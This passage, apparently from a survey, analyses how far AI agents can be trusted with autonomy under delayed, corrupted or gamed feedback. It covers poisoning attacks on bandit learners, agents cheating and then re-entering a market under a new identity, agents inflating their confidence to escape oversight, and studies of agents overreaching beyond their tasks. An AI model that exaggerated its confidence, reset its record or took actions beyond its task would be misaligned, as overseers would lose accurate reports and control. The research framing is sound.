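
An agent can also escape its record by taking a new identity, if new identities are easy to get. Economists have studied this problem since at least 2001, when Friedman and Resnick wrote about the effects of cheap pseudonyms in online markets. Gatta and colleagues apply the idea to AI agents that sell services and receive payments. They describe reputation as a form of capital. A better and longer record attracts more business, but the agent can also give up its reputation for a one-time gain by cheating on that business.

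Their model tracks both how good an agent's ratings are and how much evidence supports them. At each point, the agent can either continue honestly or cheat, lose its reputation and start again from a worse position. In simplified form, cheating pays if

G > (V − V₀) + κ + D,

where G is the immediate gain, V is the value of the future business the present record would bring, V₀ is the value of starting again, κ is the direct cost of doing so, and D is any deposit the agent forfeits.

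Suppose an agent makes $100 a day honestly. If it cheated, it would have to spend $200 on a new identity and earn nothing for 30 days while it rebuilt its record. Cheating would then cost it $3,200, and it would profit from stealing any larger amount. If rebuilding took 100 days, cheating would cost it $10,200. A good record gives an agent more to lose, but it also lets the agent steal more, because customers entrust more money to an agent with more to lose. So a long record doesn't necessarily make an agent safer to trust with a large payment.

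A deposit discourages cheating, but it ties up money that an honest agent could use. Gatta and colleagues find that this can also affect how much effort an honest agent puts into its work. They present a theoretical model and don't measure how often real agents cheat and restart. They argue that blockchain markets meet the model's conditions especially clearly. For example, ERC-8004, a 2025 proposal for the Ethereum blockchain, provides public registries of agents' identities and reputations, but a new identity may cost little to create.

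In Chiu and colleagues' market, a newcomer's score starts at a community average. This is reasonable for a genuine newcomer, but an agent with a below-average record would gain at once by returning under a new name. Starting everyone at the bottom removes that gain but puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage.

If the refund shop's supplier can rename the agent after every failed review and resubmit it with an empty record, the 90% agent has about a 21% chance of passing within ten tries. Linking the record to the supplier as well as to the agent's name would expose the repeated attempts. But a supplier may also rename an agent because its model has really changed, and then it should get a new record.

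### How little corruption misleads a learning rule

So far, the shop has reviewed one agent against a fixed threshold. A shop with several agents might instead use a learning rule to choose which agent handles each request. Theorists call this a bandit problem. In each of T rounds, the rule selects one option and receives the reward from that option only. The goal is to maximize the total reward.

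*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) showed that a small amount of false feedback can mislead two popular rules. The ε-greedy rule usually picks the option with the best average so far but sometimes picks at random, less often as time goes on. The UCB (upper confidence bound) rule adds a bonus to the average of each option it has rarely tried, then picks the highest total.

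Jun and colleagues study an attacker who can see which option the rule picked and change the reward before the rule receives it. The corruption budget, C, is the total size of these changes over the whole run. Jun and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the attacker can make either rule choose an inferior option in all but a vanishing share of rounds, while C grows only in proportion to the logarithm of T. The attacker doesn't need to know the options' true average rewards.

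In a simulation with two options, ε-greedy picked the worse one in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack, compared with 6 without the attack. UCB picked the worse option in all but two of 10 million rounds under attack, compared with 156 without it.

The attacker rarely has to interfere because, once a few false rewards have made the better option look bad, the rule seldom picks it again. In the simulation, ε-greedy picked at random with probability 1/t in round t, which gives about 10 random picks in 10,000 rounds and about 14 in a million. About half of these fall on the better option. Making the worse option look good instead would require a false reward in almost every round, so the number of false rewards would grow in proportion to T.

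The better option is then stuck like an underrated agent that the shop never allows to act.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to success-or-failure verdicts, because Jun and colleagues allow changes of any size, while a false verdict can only change a result from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1. But if someone recorded every success of a new 97% agent as a failure, its score would fall far below that of a 90% agent. A long, accurate record gives some protection. After 970 successes in 1,000 attempts, it would take nearly 80 false failures in a row to bring the 97% agent's score below 0.90.

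Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, extended the result to any bandit algorithm whose regret would normally grow more slowly than the number of rounds, T. The attacker doesn't need to know which algorithm is in use. It can make regret grow in proportion to T, so that the average loss per round doesn't approach zero, by changing the rewards by a total amount that grows only logarithmically with T.

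They also studied attackers who change a stored batch of data before the algorithm learns from it. The attacker knows the algorithm and calculates the smallest change that will make it choose a particular option. This worked on ε-greedy, UCB and also Thompson sampling, which picks options by drawing random values from a probability curve for each one. Liu and Shroff found that a small manipulation was enough even against Thompson sampling, though they remark that such Bayesian methods might seem more robust because the attacker's calculation is harder. The shop's Beta estimate is also Bayesian, but that alone doesn't protect it from false data.

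Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, reduced the total change to rewards needed to mislead UCB to about the square root of log T and proved that an attacker can't do much better. Liu and Lai (2020), in *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits*, considered an attacker who changes which option is used rather than the reward. For the shop, this would be like sending a request to one agent and recording the result under another agent's name. The number of changes needed to mislead UCB is again logarithmic in T.

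Some algorithms can learn even when an adversary chooses the rewards, but they treat the rewards they receive as real. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) proves that an attacker who falsifies those rewards can make any such algorithm with vanishing regret pick the attacker's chosen option in nearly every round. The total change to the rewards becomes negligible relative to the number of rounds as that number grows.

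Liu and Shroff explain that other researchers have designed robust algorithms by assuming a weaker attacker, who must prepare the changes for all the options before the algorithm picks one. An attacker who can wait for the pick can save the budget for the rounds that matter. A rival can therefore do more damage to the shop if it can see which agent handled a request before deciding whether to complain.

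### The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma

An agent can also gain autonomy by exaggerating its confidence. In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) study systems in which an agent reports its chance of success and is allowed to act alone if the reported chance is high enough.

In their model, the agent knows its true chance of success on a task, p, while the overseer doesn't. The agent reports a confidence r, and the overseer approves the action with a probability q(r) that depends on the report. The outcome then shows how accurate the report was. The agent's payoff is

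w_C × S(r, p) + w_A × q(r) × R,

where S is a score for accuracy, R is the reward for the task, and w_C and w_A are the weights on accuracy and autonomy. The score must be "strictly proper", which means that the agent would do best by reporting exactly p if accuracy were all that counted. One example is the Brier score, which penalizes the squared difference between the report and the outcome. The model also assumes that on some tasks the most useful action has too low a chance of success to win approval honestly.

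Lovén and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, no agent can be fully helpful, fully honest about its confidence and fully autonomous at the same time. A fully helpful agent chooses the most useful action on every task, and if it is honest, it reports that action's true chance of success. On some tasks that chance is below the threshold, so the overseer doesn't reliably approve the action.

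With a sharp threshold, an agent can achieve any two of the three. Faced with a hard refund request, it could admit it is only 60% sure and wait for a clerk. It could claim to be 95% sure and pay. Or it could choose a less useful action it is sure about, such as asking for a receipt.

The model also gives the point at which exaggeration pays. If the accuracy score is the Brier score and r_min is the threshold, the agent gains by inflating its report when

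w_A × R > w_C × (r_min − p)².

For a request with p = 0.90 and a threshold of 0.95, the right-hand side is only 0.0025 × w_C. If R is 1, the agent gains by exaggerating even when accuracy has almost 400 times the weight of autonomy. For a hard request with p = 0.60, it gains only if the weight on autonomy is at least about an eighth of the weight on accuracy.

Small exaggerations are also the hardest to detect. By the paper's formula, the shop would need about 2,400 outcomes to detect an inflation of 0.05 with error rates of 5%, but only about 50 to detect one of 0.35.

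The overseer can compensate by raising the threshold. If every task has the same reward, setting the threshold at the required competence plus √(w_A × R / w_C) makes exaggeration worthwhile only on tasks that deserve approval. The reports are still inflated, but the overseer approves the right tasks. However, the threshold can't exceed 1. If a shop requires 0.95, the overseer can add at most 0.05, so this remedy fails once w_A × R exceeds 0.0025 × w_C.

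#### The experiment

Lovén and colleagues tested the predictions on a small language model, Qwen-2.5-7B, with 100 questions in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming. They drew up to 32 answers to each question and measured the model's confidence by the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer. They abandoned prompting the model for its confidence because it gave 100% for 93% of the selected answers. A selection rule then picked the answer with the highest combined score for accuracy and for clearing the threshold. They ran 540 configurations, varying the number of answers, the weight on autonomy, the threshold and the random seed.

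When the rule rewarded only accuracy, choosing from 32 answers instead of taking the first halved the squared error of the confidence reports. The error was 41% higher with the largest weight on autonomy than with no weight on it. On tasks that the model was too unreliable to do unsupervised, 65.8% of the selected reports fell just above a threshold of 0.7, compared with 18.6% without selection and 19.2% with random selection. The clustering therefore came from the reward for clearing the threshold. All five of the paper's hypothesis tests succeeded, and did so again with two other small models.

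One of the five studies is weak evidence for the theory. Exaggeration was concentrated on tasks below the threshold, but the same pattern appeared under random selection. Lovén and colleagues attribute the pattern to the model's ordinary overconfidence on hard tasks. They also disclosed that they changed two of the tests after specifying them.

Lovén and colleagues wrote the reward for clearing the threshold into the selection rule, which had access to the correct answers. The experiment therefore supports the mathematics of the incentive, but doesn't show that deployed agents face that incentive or respond to it. They acknowledge that they didn't train an agent with such a reward, and that results for much larger models remain unknown. Their theory also assumes a single rational overseer and independent one-step tasks.

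The impossibility also depends on strong definitions. "Full autonomy" means the overseer approves every action, including those on which the agent is likely to fail, which a shop may not want. "Honest" means the report is correct for each task. By the weaker standard that many calibration tests use, the refund agent could report 0.90 for every request and pass, because it is right 90% of the time. If the shop's threshold were 0.90 or lower, the agent would satisfy all three requirements, but its reports would not help the shop decide which requests a clerk should check.

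Lovén and colleagues propose two ways to get honest reports by giving up some autonomy. The first commits the agent to handing over tasks below the threshold to someone competent, which requires a way to enforce the commitment. The second has a separate critic report the confidence and rewards the critic only for accuracy. The critic then gains nothing by exaggerating, but it needs to know the agent's chance of success as well as the agent does. If its estimates are noisy, the agent will still be allowed to attempt some tasks just below the threshold.

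## What learning theory guarantees under delay and corruption

A few false rewards can mislead standard bandit algorithms, but theorists have designed others that provably limit the damage. They have also proved limits on the harm from late feedback. These results apply to autonomy if we treat the autonomy levels as the K options, or "arms", of a bandit problem, in which a learner chooses one arm in each of T rounds.

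Suppose the refund shop has two levels. Either a specialist who never makes mistakes decides the request, or the agent decides it alone. A correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and the specialist's time costs 0.06 per request. The specialist then earns the shop 0.94 per request and the agent 0.90. The difference, 0.04, is the gap Δ. Every request the agent handles adds 0.04 to the shop's regret, so giving it 10,000 requests would add 400.

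The mapping is loose because regret sums losses over time, so one huge loss counts the same as many small ones with the same total. Most of the theorems also require rewards between 0 and 1, so the worst possible failure counts as a loss of 1. If one irreversible payment could do as much harm as 100,000 ordinary mistakes, an ordinary mistake counts as 0.00001. A guarantee that regret stays below 100 would still allow about 100 of those payments.

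Bandit algorithms also learn about an arm by trying it, so they will sometimes choose unsupervised work just to find out how well it goes. Most of them need feedback from every arm, whereas the delivery robot of Basich and colleagues received none at its top level. Some don't need feedback on the best arm, but they still need it on the worse ones, and in this example the agent is the worse arm. The theorems therefore apply only if somebody keeps giving feedback on the agent's unsupervised decisions.

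### When delay adds to regret and when it multiplies it

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that the cost of delay depends on how the rewards arise. In a stochastic problem, each arm has a fixed average reward, like the agent that is always right 90% of the time. Delay then adds an amount to the regret. In an adversarial problem, the rewards can follow any sequence, including the worst one for the learner, and delay multiplies the regret. (Rewards in an adversarial problem are still genuine. False reports come under corruption, below.)

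They proved both results with "black-box" reductions, which take any algorithm designed for immediate feedback and run it unchanged inside a wrapper. The wrapper for stochastic problems keeps a queue of unused verdicts for each arm:

1. Ask the inner algorithm which arm it would choose next.
2. If that arm's queue contains a verdict, pass it to the inner algorithm and go back to step 1.
3. If the queue is empty, use that arm for real requests until a verdict on it arrives.
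4. Put every verdict that arrives into the queue for its arm.

The inner algorithm never has to wait. It may receive the verdict on Monday's refund after making Thursday's choice, but this is harmless if the agent's success rate is constant and the delay doesn't depend on the outcome. The loss comes from the extra requests in step 3. For each arm, their number can't exceed the largest number of outcomes pending at any one time. With a fixed delay of 100 requests, the agent handles at most 100 extra requests, each with a loss of 0.04, for a total loss of at most 4.

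If the rewards change over time, a verdict from one time can't replace a verdict from another. The wrapper for adversarial problems therefore runs several copies of the inner algorithm. Each request goes to a copy that isn't waiting for a verdict, or to a new copy if all are waiting. When a verdict arrives, it goes to the copy that made the decision.

Each copy receives the verdict on its last decision before making another, but the copies don't share what they learn. With a delay of 100, there are 101 copies, and each makes about 99 of 10,000 decisions. If the inner algorithm's regret grows with the square root of the number of decisions, the copies' total regret is about 10 times (√101) that of a single copy with immediate feedback.

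György and Joulani (2020), in *Adapting to Delays and Data in Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandits*, achieved a smaller increase with a single algorithm that uses every verdict received so far. It chooses arms at random, favouring those with lower estimated losses, and reacts less strongly to each verdict when many others are missing. Its regret is at most of the order of

√(log K × (KT + D)),

where D is the total delay, the sum of the delays of all the verdicts. For 10,000 rounds with a delay of 100 each, D is a million. With two arms and a gap of 0.04, the bounds compare as follows, leaving out constant factors:

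| Problem and method | Formula | No delay | Delay of 100 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic, queues | log T / Δ + Δ × (most outcomes pending) | 230 | 234 |
| Adversarial, separate copies | √(101 × KT log K) with the delay | 118 | 1,183 |
| Adversarial, one algorithm | √(log K × (KT + D)) | 118 | 841 |

Only comparisons within a row are meaningful, because each formula omits different constants. Joulani and colleagues' bound for a delayed version of the UCB algorithm has a constant of 8 in its first term, which would raise 230 to more than 1,800. That figure would be useless as a forecast for the shop, since even choosing the worse level every time gives a regret of only 400. The bounds are more informative about how regret grows.

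In 2013, Joulani and colleagues couldn't prove that the multiplication was unavoidable in bandit problems. György and Joulani cite a later proof by Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues that, with a fixed delay d, every algorithm's regret is at least of order √(dT log K) on some sequence of rewards. That expression equals 833 in this example, so 841 leaves little room for improvement apart from the constants. For stochastic problems, the regret bound in *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (2026) still includes an added term, the average delay times its logarithm, provided the delay doesn't depend on the arm.

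The delays here are counted in requests, not days. At ten requests a day, a 30-day delay leaves about 300 verdicts pending, and at 100 a day it leaves 3,000. The extra regret in the stochastic case therefore rises from 12 to 120, even though each verdict still takes 30 days to arrive.

### Giving up on very late verdicts

Total delay can exaggerate the harm from a few extreme cases. If the first 100 verdicts never arrive and the rest arrive immediately, the total delay over 10,000 rounds is about a million, the same as when every verdict was 100 rounds late, so the bound is still about 840. But the loss on each decision is at most 1, so a learner that ignored those 100 decisions would lose at most 100 on them. Adding the 118 for learning from the others gives a bound of 218.

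*A Best-of-both-worlds Algorithm for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Masoudian, Zimmert and Seldin, 2023) shows how an algorithm can skip verdicts that take too long, without knowing the delays in advance. In each round, the algorithm counts the pending verdicts and adds the count to a running total. It sets a waiting limit proportional to the square root of that total, stops waiting for any verdict that has been pending longer, and ignores that verdict if it arrives later.

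Their previous version, from 2022, required the longest delay as an input. A single verdict that arrived only at the end would make its regret bound grow in proportion to T. The new version also works without being told whether the rewards are stochastic or adversarial. In the adversarial case, however, its delay term may be up to K^(1/3) times the best possible, a factor of about 1.6 for four autonomy levels.

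Skipping adds little loss only if few verdicts are very late. If most of the refund agent's failures surfaced after the waiting limit, the shop would skip nearly 10% of the agent's decisions, and the resulting loss would grow in proportion to T.

### What is proved when failures surface late

The queue wrapper also fails if the agent learns of successes at once and failures later, because the early verdicts in its queue are then too favourable. Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions*, point out that the bias can run in opposite directions for different arms. One arm's successes may arrive late while another's failures do, so the worse arm can have the better observed average.

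If the delay doesn't depend on the outcome, regret provably increases only by about the median delay. Even if half the verdicts never arrived, the learner would need only about twice as many decisions. The algorithm also matters. With a delay of 100, UCB may give each of several poor arms about 100 requests in turn before it learns that they are poor. Successive elimination spreads requests evenly over the remaining arms, so it waits for verdicts on all of them at the same time.

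The median delay is no longer enough if the delay depends on the outcome, since the missing verdicts might all be failures. Lancewicki and colleagues' algorithm for this case widens each arm's range of plausible averages to cover every possible outcome of the missing verdicts. It drops an arm only when its highest plausible average is below another arm's lowest. The added regret depends on how long it takes for a share 1 − Δ/4 of the verdicts to arrive.

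With its gap of 0.04, the shop has to wait for 99% of the verdicts. Suppose again that the agent's successes are known at once and its failures surface after 30 days on average. The median delay is zero, because 90% of the verdicts arrive immediately, but it takes 69 days, or 690 requests, for 99% of them to arrive. If the gap were only 0.004, the shop would have to wait 138 days for 99.9% of them.

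Han (2026), in *Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays*, considers a verification service that confirms right and wrong answers at different speeds and never reports on some of them. Han's algorithms count every missing verdict as a success, much as the shop does, so the agent looks too good while its failures are hidden. But instead of promoting an arm permanently, the algorithms keep updating its score and choose it less often as failures surface. For two arms, one of the algorithms reduces the delay term to the order of the gap times the wait, which for the shop is 0.04 × 690, or about 28.

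Because the algorithms assume success when a verdict is missing, missing verdicts on correct decisions do no harm. The guarantee holds only if failures that never surface make up a smaller share of the worse arm's decisions than the gap between the two arms' success rates. In the shop's case, the limit is 4 in every 100 decisions, or 40% of the agent's mistakes. If more than that stay hidden, the agent's score settles above the specialist's 0.94, however long the shop waits.

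Learning becomes slow well before that limit. The part of the bound that reflects ordinary learning is about four times as large when hidden failures reach half the limit, and about 100 times as large when they reach 90% of it. Han proves that no algorithm can avoid this kind of growth in general.

At the limit itself, learning can be impossible. Suppose two agents each have a record of 92% successes, 4% failures and 4% missing verdicts. In one scenario, the first agent's decisions with missing verdicts were all right and the second agent's were all wrong, so the first is right 96% of the time and the second 92%. In the other scenario, the rates are reversed. Both scenarios produce the same records, so in at least one of them, any strategy for choosing between the agents gets an average of at least 0.02 fewer decisions right per choice than always choosing the better agent. Over 10,000 decisions,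 that is at least 200 fewer right on average.

The problem is easier if the delay is itself the loss. *Delay as Payoff in MAB* (2024) gives the example of choosing a route for data packets, where the loss is a packet's travel time. If a packet is still travelling after five seconds, the loss is at least five seconds, so the learner gets some information about the route before the packet arrives. The regret added by the delay then depends on the shortest average delay among the arms, instead of the longest possible delay.

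### False verdicts within a budget

As in the attacks on bandits, C stands for the corruption budget, and each false success or failure adds 1 to it.

In 2018, Lykouris and colleagues introduced an algorithm for stochastic bandits that tolerates corruption without knowing C. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) reports that the algorithm's bound multiplied the ordinary regret by about K × C. A year later, Gupta and colleagues improved the bound by adding a term of about K × C instead of multiplying by it.

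Simple arithmetic suggests why regret should grow by about C. Suppose 20 false successes enter the agent's record. After n verdicts, they have raised its average by 20/n. The agent can therefore look as good as the specialist until n reaches 500, when the error has fallen to 0.04, the gap between them. Over those 500 decisions, regret grows by 500 × 0.04 = 20, which equals C. With a smaller gap, the difference would take more decisions to detect, but each would add less regret. Standard UCB can do much worse, as Jun and colleagues' attack showed.

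For adversarial problems, *Non-stochastic Bandits With Evolving Observations* (Bar-On and Mansour, 2024) gives a short argument that needs no special algorithm. An algorithm whose regret is at most about √(KT) on every sequence of rewards also meets that bound on the false reports, because they are themselves a sequence of rewards. Replacing the reports with the true rewards changes the algorithm's total by at most C and the best arm's total by at most C, so the true regret is at most about √(KT) + 2C.

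This argument assumes that the adversary fixes the false reports for all arms before the learner chooses, which theorists call weak corruption. A strong adversary sees the choice before falsifying reports. Algorithms for adversarial problems use inverse probability weighting, so if the agent gets 1% of the requests, each verdict on it counts 100 times. A strong adversary can wait for one of those verdicts and shift the estimate by 100 using 1 unit of its corruption budget.

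Di and Gu show how far defences against strong corruption have come. They study linear bandits, in which each option has d numerical features and its reward is a weighted sum of them. The weights can change adversarially from round to round. Their algorithm limits how far a verdict on a rarely chosen option can shift the estimates, and its regret is at most about

√(dT log K) + dC,

apart from logarithmic factors. The first term matches the best known bound without corruption. For general sets of options, the corresponding term is d√T, which with ten features is about a third of the previous best.

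The second term can't shrink much further, because Bogunovic and colleagues proved in 2021 that on some problems every algorithm has regret of at least order dC. Di and Gu's algorithm has to know C in advance, and its extension to continuous sets of options would take too much computation to be practical.

### A steady error rate exhausts the guarantee

The careless clerk confirms 60% of the agent's wrong decisions, which make up 10% of the total. If the agent handles every request, 6% of all its decisions therefore receive a false confirmation, and C is at least 0.06 × T. Leaving out constants, √(KT) + C becomes:

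| Decisions (T) | √(KT) | C | Bound per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 141 | 600 | 0.074 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,414 | 60,000 | 0.061 |

The bound on the loss per decision never falls below 0.06. A shop that always chose the worse level would lose only 0.04 per decision, so the theorem guarantees less than the shop would get by ignoring all feedback.

The clerk's errors raise the agent's recorded success rate to 0.951, above the specialist's 0.94. A learner that relies on the record will settle on the agent and lose 0.04 on every request, or 40,000 over a million, so the problem isn't just a weakness of the bound. A better algorithm can't solve it in general, because the lower bound of dC also grows in proportion to T.

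If the clerk were careless for the first 1,000 decisions and accurate afterwards, C would stop growing at about 60, and its effect over a million decisions would be negligible. These theorems are useful for faults that stop or become rarer over time. If the error rate is steady, the shop needs some verdicts it knows to be true, for example from audits.

### Verdicts that change after they arrive

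A verdict may start as a false confirmation and be corrected later, when a customer complains or the bank reverses a payment. Bar-On and Mansour model this with evolving observations. In every round, the environment can replace the verdict on any earlier decision with a new one.

To measure the inaccuracy, they add up the errors in all the current verdicts at the end of each round, counting each error as at most 1, and then add these sums over all rounds. If a fraudulent refund looks fine for 300 rounds before someone notices, it contributes 300. Writing the total as Λ, their bound on regret is

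√(KT + Λ),

apart from logarithmic factors.

Delay is the special case in which a verdict has a placeholder value of zero until the true one arrives. Each verdict then contributes at most its delay, so Λ is at most the total delay D. With two arms, 10,000 rounds and a delay of 100 rounds per verdict, the formula gives √1,020,000, or 1,010. Accurate provisional verdicts would reduce this figure. If the shop had provisional verdicts off by only 0.1 instead of 1, Λ would fall to 100,000 and the result to 346.

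Corruption is the special case in which nobody corrects a false verdict. Each false verdict then adds to Λ in every later round, as if the true verdict were infinitely late. Twenty false verdicts at the start of 10,000 rounds would add about 200,000. Treating such errors separately gives a smaller bound. The learner refuses revisions after a fixed number of rounds, and each error that remains adds at most 2 to the bound. For pure corruption, the learner can refuse revisions from the start, which gives the earlier bound of about √(KT) + 2C.

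If the shop stopped accepting revisions after 90 days, 5% of failures would still be hidden. These hidden failures make up 0.5% of the agent's decisions, so they would add at most 100 to the bound for every 10,000 decisions. This addition again grows in proportion to T.

The main theorem requires T to be at least 256 × K × (longest delay)⁴. With two arms and a delay of 100, the minimum is about 51 billion rounds, so the figures for 10,000 rounds only illustrate the formula. The theorem also assumes that the adversary fixes all rewards and revisions in advance. An agent that learned which explanations the clerk finds convincing would violate that assumption.

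### Delay and corruption together

In *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays*, Oh (2026) proves a bound for feedback that is both late and sometimes false. In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two options and receives feedback only on which one was better. For example, a clerk might compare two draft replies to a customer without scoring either. Some features, such as how long a delivery took, may become known only after the choice.

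The algorithm predicts those later features from the ones it already has. It also gives less weight to comparisons where its estimates are still uncertain, so that a false verdict can't shift them too far. With d features, the regret is at most about

d × (√T + C + 𝒟).

The delay term 𝒟 is the average delay if delays are random, and the square root of the total delay if an adversary chooses them. The algorithm doesn't take the type of delay as an input, but its tuning uses the sizes of the corruption and delay budgets.

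Oh describes the combined effect of delay and corruption as multiplicative, because false verdicts have more influence when few others have arrived. The final bound, however, adds the two. With five features, 10,000 rounds, an average random delay of 100 and 20 false comparisons, the formula gives 5 × (100 + 20 + 100), or 1,100. With 600 false comparisons (6%), it would give 4,000.

Oh also proves a lower bound for the case without late features:

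√(dT) + dC + 𝒟′,

where 𝒟′ is d times the average delay if delays are random, and √(d × total delay) if an adversary chooses them. The upper bound is therefore at most about √d times the lower one, and the corruption terms match. No algorithm could do substantially better on the hardest problems with this much false feedback.

The bound for random delays requires very long delays to be so rare that even the exponential delays in the refund example don't qualify. The version for adversarial delays allows very long delays as long as the total delay stays within a budget, but it is less favourable. If 10,000 comparisons arrive 100 rounds late on average, 𝒟 is 1,000 instead of 100. The adversary in that version may choose each delay in response to feedback that has already arrived, but not in response to the outcome of the current comparison, so the result doesn't cover feedback that arrives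 late because it reports a failure.

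## What authoritative validators can and cannot guarantee

No learning rule can overcome a steady stream of false verdicts, so designers often try to keep them out by accepting verdicts only from an authoritative source. That might be a named manager, a test suite or a signed log. The word "authoritative" covers six separate properties:

- Origin: the verdict comes from the source it names.
- Integrity: nobody has altered it since.
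- Independence: the agent neither produces the verdict nor influences it.
- Accuracy: the verdict matches the true outcome.
- Coverage: the check behind it looks at everything about the work that matters.
- Timeliness: it arrives before anyone has to rely on it.

Suppose the refund agent pays a customer $80 and the bank sends the shop a signed confirmation within seconds. The shop can verify that the message came from the bank and hasn't been changed, so the agent can't forge it. The confirmation is also right about the payment. But the bank doesn't know whether the customer was entitled to a refund. If the shop records each confirmation as a success, it will also record every wrong refund that goes through as a success.

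Poor coverage and carelessness both lead to inaccurate verdicts, but they need different remedies. A more attentive clerk will catch more of the mistakes visible in the file. Catching the others takes new evidence, such as a count of the returned goods.

### People who approve an agent's actions

Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. If the refund shop counted approvals as successes, an agent with that approval rate would pass its review about 82% of the time. But most of the requests are probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't show that users are careless.

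Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with commands it knew were dangerous. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command, so f, the share of wrong actions confirmed, was 0.864. If a refund clerk had that f and confirmed 99% of correct decisions, the 90% agent would have about a 92% chance of promotion.

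The testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A shop that measured f on a clerk's first cases of the day would underestimate f for the rest of the day.

Anthropic published these results to support replacing manual approval with an automatic check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also weren't working on their own code, and people with something to lose may be more careful. Users do reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests they pay more attention to some questions than to others, or that plans need changing more often.

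An independent study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), found a lower but still substantial error rate. In the study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action let through 96 of 238 such actions (40%) and about 94% of the actions that the task required.

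The average combines approval rates that differed widely by action. In that group, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, 35% approved the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet, and 21% approved a public post that the user was travelling.

Fatigue can't be the whole explanation. Yan had a second group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then faced about 11 prompts instead of 18, but approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. The comparison isn't clean, because each person's rules determined which prompts they saw, but fewer prompts didn't make this group stricter. Participants reported a high sense of control under every design, so asking clerks whether they feel in control wouldn't reveal the problem.

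Some of these approvals may have been deliberate, since a traveller might be glad of the call without having asked for it. Yan therefore treats what the task authorised and what the user wanted as separate standards. An approval can accurately record the user's wishes and still falsely confirm that the agent stayed within its task. The competence-aware system of Basich and colleagues has the same limitation, because it learns what its supervisor will accept.

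Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. The study warns that a run of approvals may reflect habit or fatigue instead of growing trust, which could mislead designers who want to predict future permissions from past approvals.

Other users turn off permission prompts. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had enabled automatic approval, and in 31, including some of the same cases, the prompt was uninformative. For example, some prompts named a script without showing what it would do to the user's files. These reports can't show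 how often approval fails, since they include only cases where something went wrong.

The person's judgement may also depend on the agent's. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews evidence that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. It also argues that long use of automation erodes the skills that supervision requires, an effect known since the 1980s as the irony of automation. If this is right, a refund clerk who spends a year only approving the agent's decisions will miss more mistakes by the end of it, which will improve the agent's record.

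### Correct verdicts on the output, hidden faults in the code

A person can judge an outcome correctly without knowing what caused it. In *The Observability Gap*, Wang and Wang (2026) studied an agent that wrote code to build a 3D scene with a house, a few trees and one or two cars. It started with no ready-made functions. After each run, a person looked at the finished picture, but not the code, and checked whether every object was present, touched the ground, stood clear of the others and had a plausible size. A second agent then added validated functions to a permanent library. Wang and Wang call this setup "earned autonomy", because each validated function represents trust the person has transferred to the agent.

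Three groups of ten runs used instructions that ranged from general to detailed. None of the 30 runs produced a fully correct scene.

In the clearest case, the code checked each new object for collisions with everything in the scene, including the ground. Trees and cars have to touch the ground, so every position counted as a collision, and the program timed out before placing any. When the evaluator reported missing objects, the agent reorganised the code and left the house out of the collision checks. The trees and cars then appeared, but some objects overlapped. The evaluator reported the overlap, the agent put everything back into the checks, and the original failure returned.

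The evaluator's comments were accurate each time. But several faults in the code could have produced the same picture, so the agent couldn't tell from the comments which one to fix. In a fourth group, Wang and Wang told the agent to exclude the ground from collision checks. It then succeeded within three cycles in all three tests.

That comparison is weaker than it looks because the fourth group received the solution as well as better feedback, and could run for a third cycle when the other groups stopped after two. In the clearest case, the fault began with the instructions, which had told the agent to check for collisions with all objects. The study also used only one task, one evaluator and one family of models, so although it gives a convincing example of the problem, it doesn't show how common the problem is.

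A shop can count an agent's failed decisions without knowing why they failed, but it needs to know why before relying on that count in new conditions. If every recent customer was entitled to a refund, an agent that checks each claim carefully and one that pays everyone will have the same perfect record.

### Test suites

A test suite applies the same checks to every submission, and fatigue doesn't affect its results. But a badly written test repeats the same error every time it runs.

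SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems, each taken from a bug report or feature request in an open-source project. A model changes the code without seeing the tests, and the change must pass all of them. Three expert engineers reviewed each problem before the benchmark's release in 2024 to remove those with unfair tests or unclear instructions.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems, which its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of at least 59.4% of the problems:

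- In 35.5%, the tests required details of implementation that the description didn't mention. One problem's tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used any other name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra behaviour that nobody had asked for. One description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a code change that had fixed three.
- The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

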